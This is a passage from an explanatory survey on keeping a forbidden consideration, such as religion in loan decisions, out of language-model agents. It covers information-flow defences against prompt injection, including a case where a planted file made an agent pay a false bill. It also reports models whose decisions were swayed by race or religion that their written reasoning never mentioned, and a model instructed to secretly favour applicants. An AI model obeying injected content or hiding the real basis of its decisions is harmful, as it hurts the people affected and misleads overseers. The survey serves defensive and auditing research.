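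The test combined 16 tasks with nine attacks and ran each pair three times with each of three language models, for 1,296 runs in total. Randori resisted the attack in all but two runs. The next table shows how many of 48 runs without an attack completed the user's task. Overrides are commands that let the agent trust a particular value.

| System | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.7-plus | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
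| Randori | 36 | 36 | 31 |
| Randori without overrides | – | 30 | 26 |
| CaMeL without policy checks | 32 | – | 34 |
| CaMeL with policy checks | 18 | – | 18 |

Randori was about as useful as CaMeL with its policy checks off. Turning the checks on roughly halved CaMeL's usefulness. There were only 16 distinct tasks, so the margins of error are around 20 percentage points and small differences could be due to chance. The larger gap between Randori and CaMeL with its checks on is not a like-for-like comparison, because Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies. Overrides explain part of that gap, but Randori completed more tasks even without them.

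The security results also overstate how secure all the systems are. In 97 of the 144 pairs of task and attack, the attack needed a tool that the user's task would never call, so planning before reading was generally enough to stop it. On the other pairs, Randori resisted the attack in 421 of 423 runs. CaMeL without policy checks resisted it in all but five of the 622 attacked runs that finished. Because such a benchmark can expose a weak defence but can't easily distinguish between strong ones, the theorem is better evidence for LLMbda than the score.

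Costa and colleagues had earlier tested enforcement using GPT-4o on all four sections of AgentDojo. Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. With checks, none did, excluding cases that the benchmark misjudged or the policies allowed. But the checks also reduced the ordinary agent's success on harmless banking tasks from 98.8% to 37.5%. FIDES, with the same kind of checks, completed 52.5% of those tasks.

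### Overriding a label

If labels can only become more restrictive, an agent on a long task eventually has trouble doing anything, a problem security researchers call label creep. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of agents working on tasks of up to 20 tool calls. Dividing the work among more agents slowed the spread of labels, as did assigning the sensitive tools to a few agents. But even when every agent could send data directly to the agents that needed it, labels spread to calls that introduced no sensitive data themselves. Gregory and colleagues conclude that good design has to be combined with a way to relax labels.

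*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes two ways of relaxing a label. Endorsement permits less trusted data to influence a protected decision, and declassification permits the release of restricted data. LLMbda has an explicit `endorse` command, so a reviewer can find every place where a program relaxes a label. In one example, a quarantined model sorts an email into one of a few categories, and the program endorses the category for use as the subject line of a reply. With eight categories, whoever wrote the email can influence the subject line by at most three bits (log₂ 8).

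The command has no effect in a branch that already depends on untrusted data, so untrusted text can't produce code that marks itself as trusted. A second theorem shows that endorsing data never weakens the protection of secrets. But neither safeguard prevents a planner from endorsing the wrong thing. In both of Randori's failures, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The plan endorsed whatever the file contained. A label for the file's source can't distinguish a genuine bill from a false one in the same file, and the agent couldn't have completed the user's task without trusting the file.

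Overrides can also come from people. In the agent described in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a user can endorse an email that lists ten jobs instead of approving ten separate actions. Kolluri and colleagues left out the equivalent override for secrets because whether someone should disclose private information often depends heavily on the situation. They preferred to have the user approve each disclosure, so the labels can determine when the program must ask for approval, but not whether the user should give it.

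An override that is safe against prompt injection may still be useless for keeping a consideration out of a decision. For example, a yes-or-no answer is too short to contain an instruction, but it can reveal which of two religions an applicant belongs to.

### Labels in the loan example

*An Information-Flow Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* (Teuber and Beckert, 2023) applies the same idea to decisions about people by treating a protected attribute as if it were a secret. Teuber and Beckert examined the German government's program for calculating wage tax. The program takes each employee's religious affiliation as an input because it also calculates church tax, and a programming error could have let religion affect the wage tax. The program has 35 inputs, many of them arbitrary whole numbers, so there were too many combinations to test them all. Using an automatic tool, they proved that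 religion did not affect the wage tax in any version from 2015 to 2023.

The bank wants the same kind of result from an agent. If income, debts and religion are in separate fields, the bank can label only religion as protected and refuse to act on any decision that inherits the label. Like a ban on reading the religion field, this rule is stricter than noninterference, because it also rejects decisions that used religion but would have been the same without it.

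An application letter is harder to handle, because the bank would have to label the whole letter if religion appears anywhere in it. A quarantined model could extract the income and debts, but those figures would inherit the letter's label, and so would any decision based on them. To use the figures, the bank would have to override their labels and rely on the quarantined model to have extracted them without being influenced by religion.

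The guarantee also does not restrict how the model uses the permitted facts. An agent that refused everyone whose monthly income was an odd number of dollars would satisfy noninterference for religion.

The greatest difficulty is deciding what to label. Suppose most people in one postcode share a religion, and the bank labels the religion field but not the postcode. Noninterference then requires only that changing an applicant's religion, with the postcode held fixed, doesn't change the decision. The model could still infer religion from the postcode and refuse everyone who lives there, and its decisions would have no protected label. In an invented example from Teuber and Beckert, older applicants live in different areas from younger ones. When a change of age band also changed the postcode, a lending program that ignored age gave 27% of people a different decision, compared with 23% for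 a program that used age directly.

The bank could also label the postcode, but it may have a proper use for it, such as valuing a house offered as security. It would also have to consider names, schools and regular donations. *APPA* (2026) describes a system that records sources nobody has labelled, which helps with forgotten data but not with a postcode that someone has wrongly marked as harmless. For their tests, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. No bank has a comparable list of everything that could reveal an applicant's religion, so its staff would have to decide which facts to protect before any proof could begin.

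## Telling a model to ignore a consideration, and removing it from the model

Information-flow control keeps excluded facts away from a model, or blocks actions based on what the model produces after reading them. Neither approach works well for a letter that mentions an applicant's income and church in the same paragraph. If the bank wants one model to read the whole letter and decide, it can tell the model to ignore religion, train it to do so, or edit the activations that represent religion. An instruction is easy to write and can be as specific as ordinary language allows, but it has no effect unless the model follows it. An edit doesn't depend on the model following instructions, but someone has to find the right activations to change.

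### Instructions about reasoning

*ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models follow instructions about how to reason. It paired each of 300 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, with one of six instructions: reason in a given language, stay under a word limit, end with a set disclaimer, use the structured data format JSON, write only in capitals, or avoid commas. Software checked whether the model complied. In one condition the instruction applied to the reasoning a model writes before its answer, and in the other to the explanation in the answer itself.

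Six open models followed the instructions 57.3% of the time in their answers but only 15.6% of the time in their reasoning. The best, a version of Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters, followed them 78.7% of the time in its answers and 25.0% in its reasoning. No model reasoned in capitals or in JSON when told to. All of them did better when told which language to reason in, complying at least 27% of the time. But 14 of the 52 language instructions asked for English, so a model that always reasoned in English would also have scored 27%. Compliance tended to be lower on harder sets of questions.

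Kwon and colleagues suggest that the cause may be training that rewards right answers and puts little weight on the reasoning, as DeepSeek's did. Telling a model that it had broken the rule and letting it try again raised compliance by 16.6 percentage points on average, but no model reached 45%. Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) raised one model's compliance from 11% to 27%, while its accuracy fell from 77% to 73%. With more fine-tuning, compliance reached 44% and accuracy fell to 68%. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* likewise found that models follow wording rules far less in their reasoning than in their answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied only 5% of the time with rules for its reasoning, such as not using the word "chromosome" while working through a genetics problem.

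These rules all concern wording, so they are easy to check but different from the bank's rule. Whether a model follows them doesn't show whether it relies on religion, since it could reason in capitals as instructed and still do so. The results do show that how well a model follows instructions in its answers is a poor guide to whether it will follow them in its reasoning.

### Training on written principles

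A developer can also train a model on the principles it should follow. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, a model receives a request with the relevant policy and writes out reasoning that cites the policy before answering. The developer keeps the good examples, deletes the policy from their prompts and trains the model on them, so that it learns to recall the policy and reason from it. In a further stage, a scoring model with access to the policy rewards answers that comply with it. The scoring model does not receive the written reasoning at this stage, because rewarding reasoning that looks acceptable can remove the signs of a behaviour while the behaviour continues.

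Training a model on written principles gives it practice at recognising when a principle applies, which an instruction doesn't, and nobody has to put the right rule into every prompt. But the training doesn't prevent an excluded fact from affecting the decision, and people may disagree over what a principle requires. A model trained on the bank's policy could correctly disregard an applicant's mention of a church and still treat the applicant differently because of their first name.

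### Four instructions that failed on realistic applications

Names affect models' hiring decisions even when the prompt forbids it. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models several versions of each of 111 real résumés from people in information technology, changing only the name and pronouns to suggest a different race or gender. They asked the models whether to interview each candidate and measured bias as the difference between two groups' interview rates.

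Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias:

- a short reminder that discrimination by race, gender or pregnancy is illegal;
- an emphatic warning against discriminating for or against any group, with a mention of legal consequences;
- advice to check for hidden assumptions, such as requirements the job does not really need;
- a long statement that fair hiring means judging skills, experience and potential, and that favouring a group is wrong in either direction.

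These instructions seemed to work with simple prompts, where the four open models had gaps of less than 2 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. Mistral Small's gap rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no about a job at Meta. Asking for some reasoning first removed the gaps, but they returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The largest gap was 12 points when averaged over the four instructions, and 15 points for a single combination of model, context and instruction.

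All the gaps favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. The researchers suspected that Meta's statements about diversity were responsible, but similar gaps remained after they deleted those statements. The results don't establish the cause, but they do show that a clear prohibition was not enough, since two of the four instructions specifically warned against favouring disadvantaged groups.

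Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of race or gender in any of the conditions where the decisions were biased. They also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the name and pronouns. In one example, the model accepted "Tamika Williams" because of her 20 years of experience, engineering degree and leadership. It rejected "Todd Baker", whose résumé was otherwise identical, citing his lack of experience at modern technology companies and his outdated résumé format, which it had also listed as a concern for Williams.

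The models would therefore have fully complied with a rule against mentioning race, though no one had given them one, even as race affected their decisions. Researchers have since begun to automate the search for such unmentioned influences.

### Moving activations to a midpoint

Karvonen and Marks next edited the activations of the four open models, keeping the instructions in the prompts. Their method relies on the common finding that models represent many concepts as directions among their activations. To find a direction for race, they ran each model on invented scenarios in which people's names suggested their race, and averaged the activations for each group. Let **r**₊ and **r**₋ be the two averages at one layer. The edit has four steps:

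1. Subtract one average from the other, and divide each coordinate of the result by its standard deviation, *σ*. This gives less weight to coordinates that vary a lot anyway.
2. Shrink or stretch the result to length 1, and call it **u**.
3. Find the midpoint between the groups along **u**, which is *b* = ½(**r**₊ · **u** + **r**₋ · **u**). The dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products, which gives a vector's position along **u**.
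4. Replace each new activation **v** with **v**′ = **v** − (**v** · **u** − *b*)**u**, so that its position along **u** is always *b*.

Real activations have thousands of coordinates, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the averages are (5, 8) and (1, 2), and the standard deviations are (1, 2). The difference between the averages is (4, 6), and dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation gives (4, 3). This vector has length 5, so **u** is (0.8, 0.6). The averages lie at 8.8 and 2.0 along **u**, and the midpoint is 5.4.

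Now suppose one résumé produces the activation (6, 7) under one name and (2, 4) under another.

| Activation | Before the edit | Position along **u** | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé with first name | (6, 7) | 9.0 | (3.12, 4.84) |
| Résumé with second name | (2, 4) | 4.0 | (3.12, 4.84) |
| Average of first group | (5, 8) | 8.8 | (2.28, 5.96) |
| Average of second group | (1, 2) | 2.0 | (3.72, 4.04) |

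The two versions of the résumé become identical because they differed only along **u**. The group averages now have the same position along **u**, but they still differ in another direction, and a later layer could use that difference. This difference remains because of the scaling in step 1. Without the scaling, **u** would point straight from one average to the other, and the edit would move both averages to (3, 5). An earlier method, LEACE, makes the group averages identical, which guarantees that no linear classifier can recover the attribute. As the formulas stand, the scaled edit does not provide that guarantee. Karvonen and Marks included the scaling because it reduced the damage to general ability in two of the models.

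They used the midpoint for a similar reason. A simpler edit would set the position along **u** to zero, which in the example moves the first résumé's activation by 9 units instead of 3.6. In early tests, it worked for two models but stopped the other two from giving valid answers.

### How well the edit worked

Karvonen and Marks applied the edit for both race and gender, at every layer and token position. This usually reduced the gaps to less than 1 percentage point, and always to less than 2.5. They derived the directions from invented scenarios, but the edit also worked on real résumés and on prompts about different companies. They cite an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan, who removed a set of race-related directions from two smaller models. That roughly halved the bias and did not transfer well to differently worded prompts.

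The cost varied by model. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and the interview rates are for the realistic prompts.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

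Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to the correction of bias, but this cannot fully explain the last row. If an edit only closes a gap, leaving both groups somewhere between their original rates, the overall rate can move by at most half the gap. The largest gap in any condition was 15 points, which allows a change of 7.5 points, yet Gemma-3 12B's rate rose by 13.5. The edit must also have made this model more likely to accept candidates in general. That increase doesn't discriminate between groups, but an employer that wanted only to exclude race and gender would also have changed its hiring standard.

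A small gap between groups also does not establish noninterference. If ten résumés succeeded only with a Black candidate's name and ten others only with a White candidate's name, the gap would be zero even though the name changed 20 decisions. The edit greatly reduced the average advantage of one group over another, a substantial achievement where instructions had failed, but the averages cannot show that race never affected an individual decision.

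### Blocking concepts during training

An edit like this has to run every time the model does. A developer could instead block a concept during fine-tuning, so that the model doesn't learn to depend on it. Casademunt and colleagues proposed this method, called concept ablation fine-tuning, in 2025. They identify directions in the model's activations that represent an unwanted concept and delete them during fine-tuning. Whatever the model learns has to work without those directions, and the developer can stop deleting them after training.

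Suppose the bank fine-tunes a model on old lending decisions that favoured one religion. Ordinary fine-tuning could teach the model to use religion, because that would help it reproduce those decisions. Deleting the directions for religion during training removes this benefit, so the model doesn't learn to use them from the decisions. But if the model had already learned to associate religion with reliability, it could still make that association after the deletion stops.

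Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, describe four other ways to keep a model from learning an unwanted trait:

- Remove the training examples, or parts of them, that teach the trait.
- Ask for the trait in the training prompts and drop the request afterwards, so that the model links the trait to the request.
- Push the activations towards the trait during training, so that the model has less need to learn it.
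- Subtract a penalty from the reward. If *r* is the original reward, *s* measures how strongly a response shows the trait and *λ* sets the size of the penalty, the new reward is *r* − *λs*.

The middle two supply the trait during training, whereas concept ablation removes it. Bhalla and colleagues tested all four by altering 5% of the training data to teach a model traits such as cheerfulness or overconfidence. Each method substantially reduced the trait, although removing individual tokens was less reliable for traits that spread through a whole response. These methods depend on a measurable feature of the response, such as its tone, so they would suit a bank that wanted to stop its model from flattering customers better than one that wanted to stop religion from affecting its loan decisions.

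### Blocking artefacts in clinical notes

Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, used concept blocking on a prediction task closer to the bank's. They trained models to predict whether a patient would die within 30 days of leaving hospital, based on discharge notes from intensive care. Such models can learn to rely on artefacts of how staff write notes, such as templates, separators and standard phrases, that are unrelated to the patient's condition.

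Mu and Chen used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features, with only a few active at a time. Theirs had 8,192 features, of which at most 64 were active for each token. A language model labelled every feature three times from examples of text that activated it. The researchers blocked a feature only if all three labels described it as an artefact unrelated to mortality. During fine-tuning, they subtracted the blocked features' contributions from the activations at one layer:

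**h**′ = **h** − Σ *z*ⱼ**w**ⱼ,

where **h** is the original activation, *z*ⱼ is the strength of blocked feature *j* and **w**ⱼ is its direction. Everything else in **h** passed through unchanged, including anything the autoencoder had failed to describe.

In one version, the chance that the model ranked a patient who died above one who survived rose from 83.2% to 85.8%. It rose in five of the eight versions in the main results and fell slightly in the other three. Deleting visible artefacts from the notes worked nearly as well in the first version, reaching 85.5%, but was less consistent across models. In another test, the researchers blocked equal numbers of artefact features and mortality-related features. Blocking the artefact features improved predictions and blocking the mortality-related features made them worse, so the benefit depended on which features were blocked.

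All the notes came from one hospital system, so the results do not show how the models would perform at a hospital with different templates, where relying on artefacts should do the most harm. Clinicians did not check the labels. Mu and Chen acknowledge that some apparent artefacts may carry useful clinical information.

The bank also has a different aim. A note's template has no proper bearing on a patient's health, so better predictions are a reasonable sign that blocking it has worked. In Adams's terms, the template's predictive value is undercut, whereas religion is excluded. A bank that successfully blocked religion might therefore see its predictions get worse.

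### Models built around named concepts

The methods so far look for concepts inside a model that nobody designed to be easy to read. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) criticise this approach in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They cite evidence that sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points learn different features, and that random autoencoders match trained ones on some tests. They built a model, Steerling-8B, that has named concepts from the start.

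A labelling system first assigned concepts from a library of more than 33,000 to over a trillion tokens of text. Steerling-8B then learned to predict those concepts along with the text. Just before it produces an output, it splits its activation into three parts:

**h** = **k** + **n** + **e**.

The vector **k** combines the named concepts, **n** combines unnamed concepts that the model found for itself, and **e** is the residual, whatever the other two leave out. The score for each possible token is a sum of contributions from these parts, so an auditor can calculate exactly how much each named concept added. For example, the score for "approve" might break down like this:

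| Source | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Named concept: steady income | 1.4 |
| Named concept: religion | 0.6 |
| Unnamed concepts | 1.1 |
| Residual | 0.4 |
| Total | 3.5 |

Removing the named concept of religion would lower the score to 2.9. If the highest competing score were 3.2, the decision would change. The calculation is exact, unlike an estimate from a separately trained autoencoder.

But religion can also affect the decision through the other parts. Madsen and colleagues report that named and unnamed concepts together contributed 89.3% of the scores in the final model. In the example above, they contribute 89% (3.1 ÷ 3.5), but the named concepts alone contribute only 57%. The developers tried removing the residual, which would have raised the 89.3% to 100%, but kept it because the model lost too much ability without it. They also trained the unnamed concepts to be statistically independent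 of the named ones. But their measure of dependence detects only linear relationships, and it rose during the last stage of training.

A named concept can also contain more information than its name suggests, which researchers call concept leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. Deleting the concept labelled "gender" would leave that information in place. The concepts also sit after most of the network, so earlier layers could use religion to decide how strongly to activate "steady income". The final breakdown would then attribute the effect to income. The developers do not claim that their design makes the whole computation understandable, and this gap is serious for the bank.

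How much the concept parts reduce the model's ability is hard to judge from comparisons with other models. Before instruction training, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 60.0% for Llama 3 8B and 48.2% for the older Llama 2 7B. The comparison models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In smaller experiments that compared models with and without the concept parts, Madsen and colleagues found only a small, fixed effect on how quickly performance improved with more computing power.

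### Concepts spread over several directions

Subtracting one average from another gives a single direction, which may be enough for a concept with two values. Six religions have six averages, which can differ in up to five independent directions. Removing only one would leave the others available. Karvonen and Marks tested only two racial groups and two genders, and suggest removing several directions at once for other attributes.

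Any edit based on averages would fail on some representations. Suppose a model represents applicants of religion A as (1, 1) or (−1, −1) and applicants of religion B as (1, −1) or (−1, 1), with both options equally common in each group. Both groups average (0, 0), so the method finds no direction to remove. But multiplying the two coordinates gives 1 for everyone in A and −1 for everyone in B, and a later layer could learn to compute and use this product.

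Researchers can try to avoid the problem by tying a concept to a chosen dimension of the model's representations during training, so that the developer can later delete that dimension. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025) takes this approach, but warns that even after the deletion, the concept has probably left an imprint on the remaining dimensions that someone might be able to detect.

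Removal may not last, either. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) reports tests on image generators in which one version of an erasure method suppressed a concept strongly at first, but much of the concept came back after further fine-tuning. Protecting selected parts of the network reduced the recovery. A bank that regularly updates its model on new loans should therefore repeat its tests after each update.

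### Proxies

Unlike labelling data, editing activations can block an inference that nobody anticipated when deciding which fields to label. Karvonen and Marks tested this by removing names from résumés and adding membership of a college's alumni network. They compared two historically Black institutions, Howard University and Morehouse College, with Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly White and in the same areas. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse. The same edit reduced this gap too, although the researchers had made it without using any information about colleges.

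A college can indicate prestige and education as well as race, so the original gap does not prove that the models inferred race. The edit's success is better evidence that they did, because its direction came from scenarios in which names suggested race. It suggests that the models inferred race from the college and represented it much as they represent race inferred from a name.

The edit has less effect if a model never makes that inference. A lending model could learn directly that people in one postcode default more often, without representing their religion. Removing religion from its activations would then not change how it treated the postcode.

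### One concept with two uses

The bank may forbid the model to consider a customer's religion when deciding on a loan, but need the model to consider it when booking a meeting, so that the meeting doesn't fall on a religious holiday. An instruction can state this difference in one sentence. An edit at every token position removes religion from both tasks, and so does permanently removing the concept from the model.

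A direction can also have uses that nobody knows about. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) studied a direction through which models' earlier answers influenced their later ones. Removing it eliminated most or all of that influence in 19 models. But the direction also carried part of the models' general tendency to answer yes or no, so removing it had side effects in some models. The damage tended to be greater where the direction overlapped with the directions the model used most for ordinary text. Something similar might explain why Gemma-3 12B accepted so many more candidates after its edit, although Karvonen and Marks did not test this.

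An edit applied only when needed is easier to limit to one purpose than a change to the model's training. The bank could use the edited model for the loan decision and the original model, in a separate run, to book the meeting. It would also have to keep information from the booking run out of the lending run. If the booking model wrote "avoid Friday afternoon, when the applicant attends prayers" in the customer's file, and the lending model later read the file, the input to the loan decision would again include the applicant's religion. Information-flow labels could block that note, but the bank would still need the edit for whatever the applicant's own letter revealed.

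## Testing whether a forbidden consideration was used

The bank can withhold religion from its model, tell the model to ignore it, or edit it out of the activations, but the bank still has to check whether the method worked. The written reasoning can't settle this, because a fact may affect the model's decision without appearing there. A more direct test is to change the fact and see whether the decision changes.

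### Counterfactual pairs

A counterfactual pair is two inputs that differ only in the consideration under test. The bank could copy a loan application, say the applicant is Christian in one copy and Hindu in the other, and run its model on both. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, one pair with different decisions proves a violation, since noninterference is then a 2-safety rule. Most language models answer partly at random, so the bank has to test many pairs and count how often the decisions differ.

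McNemar's test, a statistical method from 1947, compares the number of flipped decisions in each direction. Suppose the bank runs 1,000 pairs with these results:

| | Hindu version approved | Hindu version refused |
|---|---|---|
| Christian version approved | 610 | 30 |
| Christian version refused | 60 | 300 |

The model approves 67% of the Hindu versions and 64% of the Christian ones, a gap of 3 percentage points. The 910 pairs with matching decisions contribute nothing to this gap. If religion had no effect, the other 90 should split about evenly, with 45 in each direction. With *b* flips one way and *c* the other, the test statistic is

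(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 10.

Chance alone would produce a value this large about 0.16% of the time.

Religion can still affect decisions when the flips split evenly, because effects in opposite directions can cancel out. The bank can check by also running each version twice. Identical copies flip only by chance, so any extra flips between the Christian and Hindu versions come from religion. On average, the extra share equals the squared difference between an applicant's two approval probabilities, which makes small effects hard to detect. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 would add only one flip per 100 pairs.

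### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for influences that models don't mention. They call a factor an "unverbalized bias" if changing it flips significantly more decisions in one direction than in the other, by McNemar's test, and the model cites it as a consideration in no more than 30% of the responses in pairs where the decision flipped. Dismissing the factor as irrelevant counts as citing it, but merely repeating it doesn't.

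Their method works in three stages:

1. OpenAI's o3 reads 30 varied inputs for a task and proposes factors that might sway a decision. It does not receive the tested model's answers.
2. Another model writes two versions of each input for each factor, and a third judges whether the versions differ in anything else that matters. This check removed 42% of the proposed factors. The edits for school prestige, for example, often replaced a bachelor's degree with a lower one.
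3. The tested model decides on both versions, in growing batches. The researchers drop a factor if the model cites it too often or if a significant result has become very unlikely.

Testing many factors produces false alarms. If 100 factors had no effect and the researchers accepted any result with at most a 5% probability of arising by chance, they would expect five false findings. They therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of factors. The bank's result of 0.16% would just pass with 30 factors (a threshold of 0.167%) but fail with 100 (0.05%).

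The study tested seven models released in 2025 on three tasks, using 1,336 hiring inputs, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. It produced 52 findings, some of which came from testing the same attribute in different ways. In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when the application gave a minority religion instead of the majority one. The probability of such a result by chance was about one in a million. The model cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where changing the religion flipped its decision. If the test used every pair of applications, these figures imply that roughly 350 decisions flipped, about 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 in favour of the majority.

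The written reasoning in these cases often looks acceptable on its own. In one flipped pair, the model treated a debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. In another, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. Claude Sonnet 4 suspected fraud and rejected the application when it described him as Caucasian, but called the same figure a "strong income level" and approved the loan when it described him as African American.

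To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 27B to secretly favour certain applicants. The method found 34 of the 40 hidden preferences and always identified their direction. When they told the model to state its preferences openly, the method excluded all 40, as intended.

That exclusion makes the two-part definition unsuitable for the bank, whose rule forbids using religion openly as well as secretly. The first condition is enough for the bank's purposes. The method dropped religious affiliation for the other six models because they cited it too often, so its omission doesn't show that they decided without it. Some citations may have been harmless. Grok 4.1 Fast sometimes mentioned an applicant's demographic details and called them irrelevant to the loan, which Raz would permit.

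The study also uses "bias" to mean any systematic shift in decisions, whether or not the factor behind it is forbidden. Both Gemma models favoured loan applications written in formal language, and in one pair Gemma 3 27B refused a casually worded request for a holiday loan but approved the formal version. The bank would have to decide whether tone is a permitted consideration before it could call this a violation.

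### Permitted and forbidden paths

Changing a statement about religion tests only one of the ways in which religion can affect a loan. A causal graph, which draws an arrow from each cause to its effects, can show the others. Suppose that religion influences where people live, and that some employers discriminate by religion. The graph then contains four paths from an applicant's religion to the bank's decision:

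- religion → statement in the application → decision
- religion → postcode → decision
- religion → postcode → value of the house offered as security → decision
- religion → employment → income → decision

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a criterion that covers all four. Let *D*(*a*) be the decision an applicant would get if their religion were *a*. For someone of religion *a* with other observed facts *x*, counterfactual fairness requires

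Pr(*D*(*a*) = *d* | *x*, *a*) = Pr(*D*(*a*′) = *d* | *x*, *a*)

for every decision *d* and every other religion *a*′. To calculate the right-hand side, an analyst uses the observed facts to infer the applicant's background circumstances, changes the religion, and recalculates everything that religion affects. If an employer turned the applicant away because of their religion, the recalculated income will be higher. The probability of approval must still be the same.

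Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, offer two less demanding criteria. One, the absence of unresolved discrimination, forbids every path from the protected attribute to the decision unless it passes through a "resolving variable", meaning a variable through which the designer accepts the attribute's influence. Their example is graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate because they applied to more competitive departments, although their rate within departments was slightly higher than men's. A designer who accepts choice of department as a resolving variable will not count the path through it as discrimination.

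The other criterion, the absence of proxy discrimination, allows every path except those through variables that the designer has named as proxies, such as a person's name. For a proxy *P* and a decision *D*, it requires

Pr(*D* | do(*P* = *p*)) = Pr(*D* | do(*P* = *p*′)).

Here "do" means setting the proxy, as an experimenter would, instead of comparing people for whom it already differs. Nobody can randomly assign applicants a religion, but the bank can easily rewrite a statement or a name.

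Suppose the bank treats income and house value as resolving variables, and the statement and postcode as proxies. The criteria then disagree about two of the four paths:

| Path | Does changing only the statement test it? | Counterfactual fairness | No unresolved discrimination | No proxy discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | Yes | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Postcode alone | No | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
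| Postcode and house value | No | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Employment and income | No | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |

Counterfactual fairness and the proxy criterion limit the total influence, so a system can satisfy them by making the separate paths of influence cancel out. For example, the bank could value a house relative to others in its postcode, which removes the postcode's effect but keeps some of the information about the house.

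A path-specific criterion lets the designer accept or reject each path separately, which matters when one variable carries both acceptable and unacceptable influence. Religion might lower an applicant's income because employers discriminate, or because the applicant chooses not to work on a holy day. Treating income as a resolving variable accepts both effects. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) gives a definition that could reject the effect of discrimination and accept the effect of the applicant's choice. Rejecting every path gives ordinary counterfactual fairness, according to *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022).

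### When fairness requires the forbidden fact

Some of these criteria can require a system to use the attribute the bank wants to exclude. Kusner and colleagues give the example of an insurer that charges more for red cars. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of a certain race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than others. Suppose a driver's preference for red equals their aggressiveness, plus 1 if they belong to this race. If two drivers both have an aggressiveness of 3 and only the first belongs to this race, their preferences for red are 4 and 3, and an insurer that looked only at colour would charge the first driver more. An insurer that knew the drivers' race could subtract the extra point and charge them the same.

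Chiappa and Gillam correct facts in a similar way, removing the unfair influence and keeping the rest. Suppose religious discrimination has reduced an applicant's monthly income from $2,500 to $2,000, and their monthly debt payments are $750. The payments are 37.5% of actual income, which is over the bank's 35% limit, but only 30% of corrected income. To make the correction, the bank needs to know the applicant's religion. If it approves the loan, the applicant will still have to repay it from $2,000 a month.

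A causal fairness criterion limits how an attribute may affect outcomes, whereas the bank's rule limits what its model may act on. Correcting for discrimination may be fairer, but it breaks the rule. If the bank keeps the rule, it has to accept some of the attribute's influence that reaches the model through income. Kilbertus and colleagues found a related trade-off, in which a designer without access to the protected attribute generally can't remove its unresolved influence from a feature without also losing some of its accepted influence.

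### How much depends on the graph

These verdicts also depend on whether the causal graph is right. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that no criterion based only on observed data can always detect unresolved discrimination. In their proof, two different graphs produce identical data, and the same best predictor discriminates in one but not the other. Chiappa and Gillam add that ordinary methods may be unable to calculate the effect along a given path if a common cause is missing from the data.

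Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that every counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies demographic parity, and that a trivial change makes any algorithm that satisfies demographic parity counterfactually fair. Demographic parity requires only that each group have the same approval rate, which anyone can check from records of decisions. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, replies that any predictor with equal approval rates is counterfactually unfair under some causal model that fits the data.

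Silva's reply refutes the claim that the two criteria are equivalent, but it also means that an auditor can't verify counterfactual fairness from the data alone. The bank can test one part of the graph by editing applications and measuring how the statement, postcode and income affect its own model. But it can't use edited applications to establish whether religion affects people's incomes or postcodes, because that is a question about society.

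### Altering the written reasoning

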